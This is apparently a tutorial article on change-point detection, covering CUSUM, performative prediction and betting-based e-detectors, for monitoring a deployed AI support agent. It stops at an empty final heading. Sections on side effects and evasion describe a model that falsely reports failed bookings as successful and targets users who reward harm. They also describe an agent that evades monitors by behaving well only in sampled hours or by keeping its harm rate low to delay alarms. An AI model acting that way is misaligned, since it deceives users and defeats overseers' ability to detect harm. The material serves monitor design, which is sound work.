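# Detecting a change in a deployed system that causes the change itself

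## When a deployed system changes the data it is judged on

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics for detecting, while data are still arriving, that the process behind them has changed. It grew out of quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, according to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011), and engineers now apply it to power grids, internet traffic and epidemics. The standard theory assumes the change comes from outside, at an unknown time. AI systems in public use fit that assumption badly, because their outputs help determine which data arrive next.

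For example, an AI agent might answer 5,000 customer-support requests a day, and staff might read 100 of each day's answers, chosen at random. If about 1% of the agent's answers are harmful errors, such as a refund promise the company won't honour or instructions that lock a customer out of an account, it gives about 50 harmful answers a day. Staff can expect to see one of them.

The results of these checks form a data stream, a sequence of observations that arrive one after another. The stream has a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible result, here 99% for an acceptable answer and 1% for a harmful one. The 1% is the baseline, the rate that the monitor treats as normal. Suppose the true rate jumps to 3% one Tuesday. That Tuesday is the change point. The staff can't observe it directly because they see only daily counts of harmful answers. They need an alarm rule that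 turns those counts into a decision, such as "raise the alarm on any day with three or more harmful answers". An alarm before the change is a false alarm, and the time from the change to the first alarm after it is the detection delay.

### Why caution costs time

Chance alone moves the count. At the baseline rate, a random 100 answers contain three or more harmful ones on about 8% of days, so the rule of three produces a false alarm every 13 days on average. The staff can demand more evidence, at a price:

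| Alarm when the staff find | Average time to a false alarm (rate stays at 1%) | Average delay (rate jumps to 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors in a day | 13 days | 1.7 days |
| 4 or more errors in a day | 54 days | 2.8 days |
| 5 or more errors in a day | 291 days | 5.5 days |
| 12 or more errors in a five-day block | 960 days | 6.1 days, if the jump falls at the start of a block |

Chance alone often raises the error count for a day, but rarely for a whole week. As answers accumulate, chance fluctuations partly cancel, while a real rise to 3% keeps adding two extra errors to every day's sample. Stronger evidence of a real change therefore requires a longer wait. At 3%, the agent gives 100 more harmful answers a day than before, or about 550 over a delay of 5.5 days.

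*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the same trade-off in a simulation where the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With an alarm threshold of 2, the detector finds the change 60 observations late. A threshold of 1 would have reacted faster after the change, but it sets off a false alarm at observation 112.

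The five-day rule in the table is better than the rule of five errors in a day because it gives a third as many false alarms for about half a day more delay. A rule that judges each day alone ignores the evidence from earlier days. CUSUM, a detector that keeps a running sum of the evidence, is designed to avoid this.

The middle column corresponds to what this literature calls the average run length. A designer sets a false-alarm budget by choosing the shortest acceptable average run length. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) measures the delay as the average wait from the change to the alarm, counting only cases with no alarm before the change.

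### The same model, a different error rate

The example so far leaves out the agent's effect on who comes back and what they ask. Suppose 90% of requests are routine and 10% are difficult, and the agent makes harmful errors on 0.5% of the routine ones and 5.5% of the difficult ones. The overall rate is then the 1% baseline. Customers with routine problems get good help and stop writing, while those with difficult problems get poor help and write again. Once difficult requests make up half the total, the harmful error rate is 3%, though the agent answers each kind of request as well as before. The alarm would be correct because the harm is real, but going back to last month's version of the model would not help.

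Some evidence for such effects comes from internal research at Zendesk, which sells customer-service software. *Better Contact Center AI Drives Interaction Volumes Up, Not Down, Finds Zendesk* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that customers using its AI had automated 41% of their interactions on average, and that their total contacts had roughly doubled. Adrian McDermott, Zendesk's technology chief, thinks that people who get efficient help come back with new questions. He may be right, but these are a vendor's figures, and they would look the same if fast-growing companies were the most eager to automate.

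Requests to chatbots change over time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, took prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 and sorted them into twelve periods. They then trained small open models on older or newer prompts and had GPT-4o compare the answers. In one case, a model trained on data from periods 0 to 3 was tested on prompts from period 7. It lost 53% of the comparisons against a counterpart trained on data up to period 7, and tied 15%. Such a comparison can't show why the prompts changed. New users may have arrived, or existing users may have learned from earlier answers what was worth asking.

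### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback its standard mathematical form. Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Deploying θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and deploying another model would have produced another distribution. Their example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant more interest for that reason, and so makes default more likely. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

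PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on one observation Z. The difficulty is that θ appears twice, so changing the model changes both its predictions and the data used to evaluate them.

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data its own deployment would produce.

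The stable and optimal models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, and the model predicts that chance to be 1/2 + θX. Here μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is how strongly the prediction moves the outcome. Under squared loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

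When μ and ε are both 0.2, a model fitted to the coin before deployment has θ = 0.2. Repeated retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and towards the stable value of 0.25. At that value, the model predicts heads with 75% probability when X is +1, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 0.333 and predicts heads with 83% probability for the same X, but heads come up 77% of the time. Its loss is still lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict.

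Stability is hard for a monitor to interpret. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". Steady numbers may mean only that the agent and its customers have settled into a pattern, possibly a bad one, and data from that pattern won't reveal a better alternative.

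Retraining does not always settle at a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the data respond only mildly to a change of model. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, find that even when retraining converges, errors in one round pass into the next round's data. Conventional confidence regions ignore these inherited errors and can miss the stable point much more often than they should. One of their test cases is a language-model system whose choices determine its own later training data.

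The basic framework also assumes that the same model, deployed at two different times, produces the same data, so it ignores changes caused by seasons, competitors and product launches. Staff may also draw the wrong conclusions about everyone else from the customers they can observe. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish effects on existing users from effects on all potential users. In their worst case, existing users fulfil the model's predictions while the wider population defies them.

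### Side effects, rewards and evasion

An outside shift is one that would have happened without the system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction algorithm that is trained only on summer data and then used in snow. A self-caused shift comes from the system's own outputs. It isn't necessarily bad, since a collision warning that works will prevent the crashes it predicts. A system can cause such a shift in three ways, which need different defences.

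A deployed system most commonly changes its own data as a side effect. People act on its outputs, and their actions change its next inputs, even if nothing in training favours this result. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of lenders whose models decide which loans to approve. Future training data then contain only approved loans, so nobody learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

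Shifts can also arise because training rewards them. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve the system's score but the learner acts as if that opportunity did not exist. They argue that changing the training method can reveal such an incentive even when the scoring method stays the same.

In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns the agent half a point more now but lowers its reward on the next move by a full point. The researchers set the agent to count only the present reward, so it should defect every time, and ordinary learners almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. The selection step had favored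 learners that improved their own future conditions, although no single learner was supposed to look ahead.

A company can build the same selection step without noticing. Suppose it runs several versions of the support agent and each month keeps the one with the lowest error rate. If one version drives away customers with difficult problems, their share of requests might fall from 10% to 2%. That version's error rate would then fall from 1% to 0.6%, even though its answers were no better.

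Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Some drift was built into the simulation, so the result shows that the training method can amplify drift. Their remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from conditions it has created. It worked well in the simple tests but poorly in the recommender.

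Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) later explained part of that failure in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They argue that context swapping only weakens the incentive, because each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced. In the same simulation, they scored recommenders as if users' preferences had developed without the recommender's influence. Preferences drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted, even under a recommender that chose at random. A recommender can therefore still change users' preferences as a side effect when it isn't rewarded for doing so.

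The reward route also occurs with simple training methods. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, learned to recommend items that altered simulated users' preferences. The closest case to the support agent is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), where Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

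In another setting, therapy-style conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest. For the support agent, 2% of requests would be 100 a day, and the staff's sample would include two of them on average. Two extra errors a day are noticeable against a baseline of one if the reader recognises them as errors, but a false booking confirmation looks like good service to anyone who reads only the conversation.

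The remaining case is evasion, where a system chooses its behaviour to delay the alarm. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, point out that fraudsters and spammers have long adapted to the software that screens them, so its owners have to keep retraining it. With an AI agent, the monitored system itself would adapt. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them. This raises a suspicion that they behave differently in normal use, but does not show that they do.

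A support agent wouldn't need much sophistication to avoid detection. If the staff read only answers from office hours, it could be careful only during those hours. Random sampling would prevent this, but the agent could still delay detection by keeping its harmful rate lower. Under the rule of five errors in a day, raising that rate to 2% instead of 3% would increase the average delay from 5.5 days to about 20. Training could accidentally encourage such behaviour, since penalising every error that the staff find favours errors that they miss.

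### What the designer has to ask

Suppose the staff's count rises from one error a day to three. The cause could be a holiday rush, returning customers, or a model that has learned to suit the wrong people. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) make the general point that changes with different causes can look alike in the data but need different responses. Gower-Winter and colleagues stress that ordinary drift detectors detect a change without identifying its cause.

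The designer of a monitor therefore has three questions to answer. The first is whether anything has changed, which the daily counts and an alarm rule address. The second is whether the system caused the change. Counts alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the requests would have looked like if the agent had answered differently. The third is whether the system could be hiding a change. This question applies even when the staff find no errors, as happens on more than one day in three at the baseline rate.

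## Set the false-alarm budget and predict the delay

To combine the evidence from different days, CUSUM scores each observation by how strongly it favours a change. The standard score is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the observation is under the changed distribution than under the baseline.

For the support agent, suppose again that the rate of harmful answers jumps from 1% to 3%. A harmful answer is three times as likely after the jump, so it scores log 3, or 1.10 (all logarithms here are natural). The probability of an acceptable answer falls from 99% to 97%, so it scores log(97/99), or −0.02. Likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and a day's sample of 100 answers with k harmful ones scores about 1.12k − 2.04.

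The average daily score is −0.92 at the baseline rate and +1.32 after the jump. The second number is the KL divergence, written D below, which is the average evidence for the change that one observation (here, one day's sample) gives when the change is real. The average score is negative before the change and positive after it whenever the two distributions differ.

### CUSUM by hand

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published CUSUM in 1954. Its running sum, S, starts at zero and follows a one-line recursion:

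S today = max(0, S yesterday + today's score)

It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. With h = 5 and the jump on a Tuesday, six days might look like this:

| Day | Harmful answers in 100 | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 2 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sunday | 0 | −2.04 | 0 (restart) |
| Monday | 1 | −0.92 | 0 (restart) |
| Tuesday | 3 | +1.32 | 1.32 |
| Wednesday | 4 | +2.44 | 3.76 |
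| Thursday | 3 | +1.32 | 5.08 (alarm) |

No day reached five errors, so the rule of five errors in a day would have missed all of this. The staff can also estimate the change point from the last restart, on Monday.

Without the restart, a long period of good behaviour would delay the detection of later bad behaviour. After a normal year the plain sum would be near −336, and at +1.32 a day it would take more than eight months just to get back to zero.

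Staff can run nearly the same detector without logarithms. Each day they add the number of errors, subtract two, and reset the total to zero if it falls below. This is CUSUM for a jump from 1% to 3.5%, with every score divided by 1.28. Its exact averages, with the old rule for comparison, are:

| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm (rate stays at 1%) | Average delay (rate jumps to 3%) |
|---|---|---|
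| 5 or more errors in a day | 291 days | 5.5 days |
| Running total reaches 3 | 159 days | 3.4 days |
| Running total reaches 4 | 577 days | 4.4 days |
| Running total reaches 5 | 2,090 days | 5.4 days |

At a threshold of five, the running total detects the change as quickly as the old rule, with a seventh as many false alarms. Each extra point on the threshold makes false alarms about 3.6 times rarer and delays detection by one more day.

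### Three definitions of a good detector

Which detector is best depends on what is known about the change point. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out the three main formulations.

Albert Shiryaev treated the change point as random, with a known prior distribution. In the standard version, the change has the same small chance ρ of arriving at each step. The best detector tracks the probability that the change has already happened, given the data so far, and raises an alarm when that probability is high enough. It has the shortest average delay of any rule whose probability of a false alarm is at most α. The prior matters little if changes are rare. With ρ at 1% a day, it adds only 0.01 to the 1.32 units of evidence from each day's sample. But a team with a newly deployed agent has no record from which to estimate ρ.

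Gary Lorden assumed only that the change point is a fixed, unknown time. He measured a detector by its average delay under the worst possible change time and the worst possible history of observations before it. Moshe Pollak's less pessimistic measure also takes the worst change time, but averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred. Lorden's measure also covers a change whose timing depends on the earlier data, which matters when the monitored system can determine when the change occurs.

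Without a prior, limiting the probability of a false alarm is no use. CUSUM is certain to raise one eventually, as *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) points out. Lorden and Pollak therefore limit how often false alarms occur, by requiring the average time to a false alarm to be at least γ, the false-alarm budget.

Lorden showed that the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows. George Moustakides then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal on Lorden's measure: if the threshold makes the average time to a false alarm equal to γ, no other rule that meets the budget has a shorter worst-case delay. The theorem requires independent observations and full knowledge of the distributions before and after the change.

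CUSUM's average delay is longest when the sum is at zero as the change arrives, because the sum can't fall below zero. The delays in the table above for the running total are these worst-case averages.

The main alternative to CUSUM, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. Its delay on Pollak's measure stays within a constant of the best possible as γ grows.

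### Why the delay grows with the logarithm

Lorden's law gives the best achievable delay when γ is large:

delay ≈ log γ / D

After the change, the sum rises by D per observation on average, so it takes about h/D observations to reach h.

The logarithm comes from the false alarms. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, give a short proof that a threshold of h keeps the average time to a false alarm at e^h or more. It uses the Shiryaev-Roberts total, R:

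1. Under the baseline, the likelihood ratio of one observation averages exactly 1. Weighting f₁/f₀ by the baseline probabilities f₀ leaves f₁, which sums to 1.
2. Each new observation adds one more candidate change point to R and multiplies every term by a factor that averages 1. So R grows by exactly 1 per observation on average.
3. The same holds at a random stopping time, under mild conditions. If a detector stops when R reaches e^h, the average of R at that moment equals the average number of observations taken.
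4. R is at least e^h when the detector stops, so the average number of observations is at least e^h too.
5. CUSUM uses only the largest term of R, so it cannot reach its threshold sooner.

Setting h = log γ therefore meets the budget. Raising h by 1 adds 1/D observations to the delay and multiplies the guaranteed time to a false alarm by e, about 2.7.

For the running total with a threshold of four, h is 5.1, so the guarantee is an average of at least e^h, or 166 days, between false alarms. The true average is 577 days. The law for the delay is more accurate: with D = 1.32 a day, it predicts 3.9, 4.8 and 5.8 days for the three running-total rules, each about half a day too long.

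A designer can also use the law to compare ways of shortening the delay. A false-alarm budget ten times looser shortens the predicted delay by only 1.7 days. If the staff read 200 answers a day instead of 100, D doubles and the predicted delay halves, from 5.8 days to 2.9 for the strictest rule.

### A case with exact formulas

Most exact calculations need a computer, because the sum usually jumps past its threshold instead of landing on it. Brownian motion avoids the problem. It is a continuous random path, the limit of adding up very many tiny independent observations. Suppose the path has no trend before the change and drifts upwards at μ per unit of time afterwards, while its variance grows by 1 per unit of time throughout. Then D = μ²/2, and Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, quote these formulas for CUSUM:

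average time to a false alarm = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

average delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1)

Setting the first expression equal to γ gives h, and putting h into the second gives the delay. With μ = 1 and γ = 10,000, e^h − h − 1 must equal 5,000, so h is about 8.5 and the delay about 15. With γ = 1,000,000, h is about 13.1 and the delay about 24, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only about 9 units of time to the delay.

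A smaller shift takes much longer to detect. With γ = 10,000, the delay is 49 for μ = 0.5, more than three times the delay for μ = 1. These predictions assume that μ stays fixed as γ grows, but a system trying to evade detection need not keep it fixed.

Lorden's law predicts 18.4 and 27.6 where the exact delays are 15.0 and 24.2. The error is 3.4 both times, so it matters less as the delay gets longer. For large γ, the exact formulas simplify to a better approximation:

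delay ≈ (log(γD) − 1) / D

The corrected formula's prediction also doesn't depend on the unit of time. If the support team counts time in answers instead of days, the budget of 577 days becomes 57,700 answers and D becomes 0.0132 per answer. The plain law then predicts a delay of 833 answers, or 8.3 days, instead of 4.8 days, even though nothing about the agent or the staff has changed. The corrected formula gives 4.3 days in either unit, close to the true 4.4.

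### Choosing γ

A false alarm costs money and so does a day of undetected harm. Write C for the cost of a false alarm, c for the cost of each day that a real change goes unnoticed, and M for the average number of days between real changes. False alarms then cost about C/γ a day. Delays cost c × log γ / D per change, plus a constant, and there is one change every M days. The total is lowest when

γ = C × M × D / c

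Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 in engineers' time and lost service, the 100 extra harmful answers a day cost $20 each, and the error rate jumps about once a year. Then γ should be 5,000 × 365 × 1.32 / 2,000, or about 1,200 days. That falls between the table's rows for running-total thresholds of four and five. The choice between them hardly matters, because they cost about $11,900 and $11,600 a year. A threshold of three costs $18,200 a year, mostly in false alarms.

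These inputs are guesses, and M is the least reliable. But the loss curve is flat near its minimum, so a guess that is wrong by a factor of two increases the loss only slightly. Shiryaev's problem has the same structure, and Veeravalli and Banerjee solve it by minimising the average delay plus a fixed penalty for a false alarm.

A team's capacity to investigate alarms can require a larger γ than cost does. A company might run 200 such monitors, one for each combination of product and language, and have a team that can investigate one false alarm a week. Each monitor then needs a γ of at least 200 weeks, or 1,400 days. Raising the threshold from four to five would cut the team's false alarms from 2.4 a week to 0.7, which leaves time for real alarms but adds a day to the delay. A team that can't keep up will start to ignore alarms, and the calculated delay will no longer predict when it responds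 to a real change.

γ is also only an average. In their survey, Xie and colleagues note that for high thresholds the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, which has a wide spread. A monitor with a budget of one year has a 63% chance of a false alarm within its first year. With a budget of 2,090 days the chance is still 16%.

### When the changed distribution is unknown

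So far we have assumed that the staff knew the new error rate in advance. In practice they might know the baseline from past data but have to guess the size of the jump.

A guess that is too high can make smaller shifts hard to detect. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) warn in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* that CUSUM can have almost no power against shifts less than half the size it assumes. The running total subtracts two errors a day, so if the true rate rises only to 1.5%, the total still tends to fall, and an alarm requires a chance run of errors. With a threshold of five, the average delay is 5.4 days for a jump to 3%, 20 days for 2%, and 101 days for 1.5%.

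The Brownian case allows a comparison with the best possible design. Hadjiliadis and Poor (2007), in *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian motion model*, study a pair of CUSUMs that watch for drift in either direction, and need the average alarm time of a CUSUM when the drift is not the one it assumes. It is 2(e^(yν) − yν − 1)/y², where ν is h divided by the assumed drift, and y is the assumed drift minus twice the true one (when y is zero, the formula becomes ν²). With γ = 10,000, it gives these delays:

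| True drift | CUSUM designed for drift 1 | CUSUM designed for drift 0.5 | CUSUM designed for the true drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 49 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 524 | 204 | 153 |

Designing for the smaller drift adds 3 units to the delay if the shift is large, and saves 24 or 320 units if it isn't. If the staff can run only one CUSUM, they should design it for the smallest shift they would want to act on.

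A wrong baseline can make false alarms much more frequent than planned. If the agent's normal error rate is 1.5%, the monitor meant to raise a false alarm every 2,090 days raises one every 101 days. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tested CUSUM on yes/no data with both assumed rates 0.1 too high. CUSUM's delays were substantially longer than those of a detector that does not need the rates.

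The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) approach doesn't require a guess at the new distribution. At each step it tries every possible change point with every possible new distribution and uses the pair that fits the data best. Lorden proved that for a broad family of distributions, whatever the true shift, its delay approaches log γ / D as γ grows, just as it would if the detector had known the shift in advance. GLR takes more computation, though, because it generally has no one-line recursion and must go back over the whole history at each new observation.

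A window-limited GLR saves computation by considering only recent change points, but its window must be at least as long as the target detection delay. If the window is too short, the GLR loses sensitivity to small shifts. For the support agent with γ at 2,090 days, the window must cover at least 6 days of data to catch a jump to 3%, 20 days for a jump to 2%, and 70 days for a jump to 1.5%.

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) proposes a compromise that takes less computation. It estimates the new distribution from the last w observations and uses the estimate in the ordinary CUSUM recursion. The best w and the computation per observation grow only with the square root of log γ, while the computation for window-limited GLR grows with the square of log γ. However, estimation errors add some delay. In the paper's example, where the mean of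 a noisy signal rises by one standard deviation, the evidence per observation falls from 1/2 to about 1/2 − 1/(2w), so a window of ten observations loses a tenth of it. A designer who doesn't know the best w can run all windows up to some length W in parallel, but must raise the threshold from log γ to log(Wγ). For 20 windows and γ = 10,000, the threshold rises from 9.2 to 12.2.

For some kinds of data, the full search now also takes little computation. Romano and colleagues' algorithm, FOCuS, runs CUSUM for all possible shifts in a signal's mean at once. It stores the results as a curve made of quadratic pieces and discards any piece that can no longer produce the maximum. After a million observations, fewer than 15 pieces remain on average for shifts in a given direction. In simulations with γ at a million, a set of ten ordinary CUSUMs detected the change slightly sooner than FOCuS when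 the true shift matched one of the ten assumed sizes, because it could use a lower threshold. It was often slower when the shift fell between those sizes. *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning* (2023) uses the same technique for yes/no observations, such as the support team's error labels.

With one count a day, the support team has enough computing power for any of these methods. The amount of computation starts to matter when a monitor scores thousands of outputs a second.

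## Check which guarantees survive feedback

The figures for CUSUM rest on four assumptions, which Xie and colleagues also start from in their survey: observations are independent, the staff know the baseline, the change point doesn't depend on the data, and the data follow one fixed distribution after the change. The support agent can break all four. A customer who gets a bad answer writes again, so today's requests depend on yesterday's answers. Customers' reactions also change the share of difficult requests, which changes the error rate that the staff took as normal. If the company retrains the agent after a bad week, the change point depends on the data. The retrained agent may then keep changing, so its error rate may not settle at 3% or any other value.

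The false-alarm guarantee can still hold under feedback if the staff define the baseline correctly. A guarantee on the detection delay requires more than a correct baseline, because the delay depends on what the agent does after the change.

### When the system picks the moment

George Moustakides, who proved that CUSUM is optimal on Lorden's measure, later asked what each measure of delay assumes about the cause of the change. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, treats the change as a decision. At each step, something looks at all the data so far and picks a probability of switching to the changed distribution. The three standard measures differ in how much freedom they allow this decision:

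| Measure | Overall chance of a change at each time | Can that chance depend on the data so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev | Known in advance | No |
| Pollak | Unknown, so the measure takes the worst case | No |
| Lorden | Unknown, so the measure takes the worst case | Yes, and the measure takes the worst case |

The worst rule for deciding when to change puts all its probability on the history that leaves the detector slowest to react. Lorden's measure therefore uses the worst history, and so covers a system that chooses when to change based on its own record. Moustakides addresses the common criticism that this measure is too pessimistic. He argues that Shiryaev's and Pollak's measures give lower figures because they are defined for a narrower problem.

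This freedom helps the agent very little against CUSUM. The worst moment for the staff is when the sum is at zero, but with the running-total rule and a threshold of five, it is at zero on about 88% of normal days. An agent that waits for such a day before jumping to 3% gets an average detection delay of 5.4 days, compared with 5.2 days for one that jumps on a random day.

Shiryaev's detector has no such protection. Suppose it assumes a 1% chance of a change each day, but the company retrains the agent only after bad weeks. The true chance is then close to zero in good weeks and much higher after bad ones. The detector therefore computes the wrong probability that the change has happened, and its limit on false alarms is also wrong. A more elaborate prior can allow for this. *Bayesian quickest detection with observation-changepoint feedback* (Ludkovski, 2012) studies models where the observations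 and the change point influence each other, and computes detectors for them by simulation. But the designer has to specify how the data affect the change, and a team with a new agent rarely knows this.

Moustakides also warns that testing monitors in simulation by inserting the change at an arbitrary time favours detectors that rely on the change being unrelated to the data. The support team should also run tests where the change follows a bad week or a day when the total is at zero.

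Lorden's measure accounts for when the system changes but not what it changes to. In Moustakides's model, the data follow the same distribution after every change, whatever caused it. An agent can still delay the alarm by choosing a smaller rise, and CUSUM's optimality for a jump to 3% doesn't apply to that case.

### A bet against the baseline

False alarms are easier to control than delay, and a bet shows why. Suppose someone claims that, whatever has happened so far, the next answer the staff check has at most a 1% chance of being harmful. The staff bet against this claim, starting with $1. After a harmful answer their money is multiplied by 5. After an acceptable one it is multiplied by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the chance of harm is exactly 1%, the average factor is

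0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

If the chance is lower, the average factor is lower too. At 0.5%, for example, it is 0.98. So as long as the claim is true, the staff can't expect to make money.

The two multipliers are the likelihood ratios for a 5% error rate against a 1% rate, and CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these same ratios. The usual proof of CUSUM's false-alarm guarantee assumes independent observations from a known distribution, whereas the bet assumes only that each checked answer has at most a 1% chance of being harmful, given the past. As long as that holds, the bet stays fair or unfavourable, even if the agent drives customers away, attracts new ones or teaches them to ask different questions.

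The staff's money is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose average under the baseline is at most 1, no matter when one stops. Ville's inequality limits the probability that an e-process ever gets large. If the claim is true, $1 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching $10,000.

A single bet makes a poor monitor, though, for the same reason that CUSUM needs its restart: the money shrinks during normal operation and would have to recover first. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new $1 bet at every check and adding up all the money:

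total now = factor × (previous total + 1)

This is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure with a weaker assumption, and the proof of its false-alarm guarantee still holds. As long as the claim is true, the total grows by at most 1 per check on average, so with an alarm threshold of γ, a false alarm takes at least γ checks on average. Tracking only the largest bet instead of the sum gives a version of CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the normal data have no stable distribution, because it reaches the same threshold sooner with the same guarantee.

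One example of the method uses the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. The baseline was that the team loses by at least one point per game on average, and the only other assumption was that no game ends with a margin above 80. The results varied too much between seasons for any standard model to fit. With a target of 1,000 games between false alarms, the detector found an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

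Their false-alarm guarantee requires no assumptions about the change. They suggest imagining an adversary who watches the data, decides when normal operation ends and chooses what comes next. Nothing this adversary does after the change can cause a false alarm, because a false alarm is by definition one raised while the baseline still holds.

A mortgage portfolio keeps changing while it is monitored. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitors a model that scores how likely borrowers are to repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, although the scores may still rank them as well as before. Each month the monitor takes the number of early repayments as given and bets on which loans will be repaid. The portfolio can depend on anything that happened in earlier months, because the expected factor by which each bet multiplies the monitor's running total is at most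 1 given the past. With an alarm threshold of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

On Freddie Mac loans from January 2016 to August 2025, a separate detector for the overall level of repayments crossed its threshold in January 2018, but the bet on the scores never crossed its own. The guarantee still assumes that each loan's outcome is independent of the others, given the past and the month's general conditions. This assumption would fail if borrowers copied their neighbours.

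### How long the bet takes

The delay follows from Lorden's law, log γ / D. Suppose γ is 10,000 checks, or 100 days for the support team, so that log γ = 9.21. A harmful answer adds log 5 = 1.609 to the logarithm of the money, and an acceptable one subtracts 0.0412. If the true error rate jumps to 5%, the average gain per check is

D = 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.0413

The delay is then about 9.21/0.0413 = 223 checks, a little over two days.

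At a true error rate of 2%, the average change in the log of the money is 0.02 × 1.609 − 0.98 × 0.0412 = −0.0082 per check, so the bet typically loses money even though the agent's error rate has doubled. The average amount of money still grows by 4% per check, but a few very lucky runs account for all of that growth. The bet breaks even in the long run at an error rate of 2.5%. Below that rate, it has the same weakness as a CUSUM designed for too large a jump.

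A bet tuned to 2% multiplies the money by 2 after a harmful answer and by 0.98/0.99 otherwise. Its D is

0.02 × log 2 + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.99) = 0.0039

and the delay is about 2,350 checks, or 23.5 days. The rise above the baseline is a quarter as large as before (one percentage point instead of four), and the delay is ten times as long.

Staff who don't know which rise to expect can split each dollar evenly between the two bets. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the false-alarm guarantee holds. In the worst case, the successful half must reach twice the threshold, which adds log 2 to the evidence required. The delay rises to about 240 checks for a jump to 5% and 2,530 for a jump to 2%. Staff can also revise the multipliers as they learn, provided they set them before seeing the next answer and keep the average factor at most 1 under the baseline.

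Feedback matters more for these delays than for false alarms. When Shin and colleagues analyse delay, they typically assume that the data after the change are independent of the earlier data and come from a single distribution. The betting example needs neither assumption if, after the change, the chance of harm is at least 5% at every check, however the agent and its customers react to each other. The expected gain in log money is then at least 0.0413 per check. The last answer before the alarm can take log money past the threshold by at most log 5, so the average delay is at most (9.21 + 1.61)/0.0413 = 262 checks. This bound doesn't cover an agent whose chance of causing harm sometimes drops below 5%.

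### Where the false-alarm bound fails

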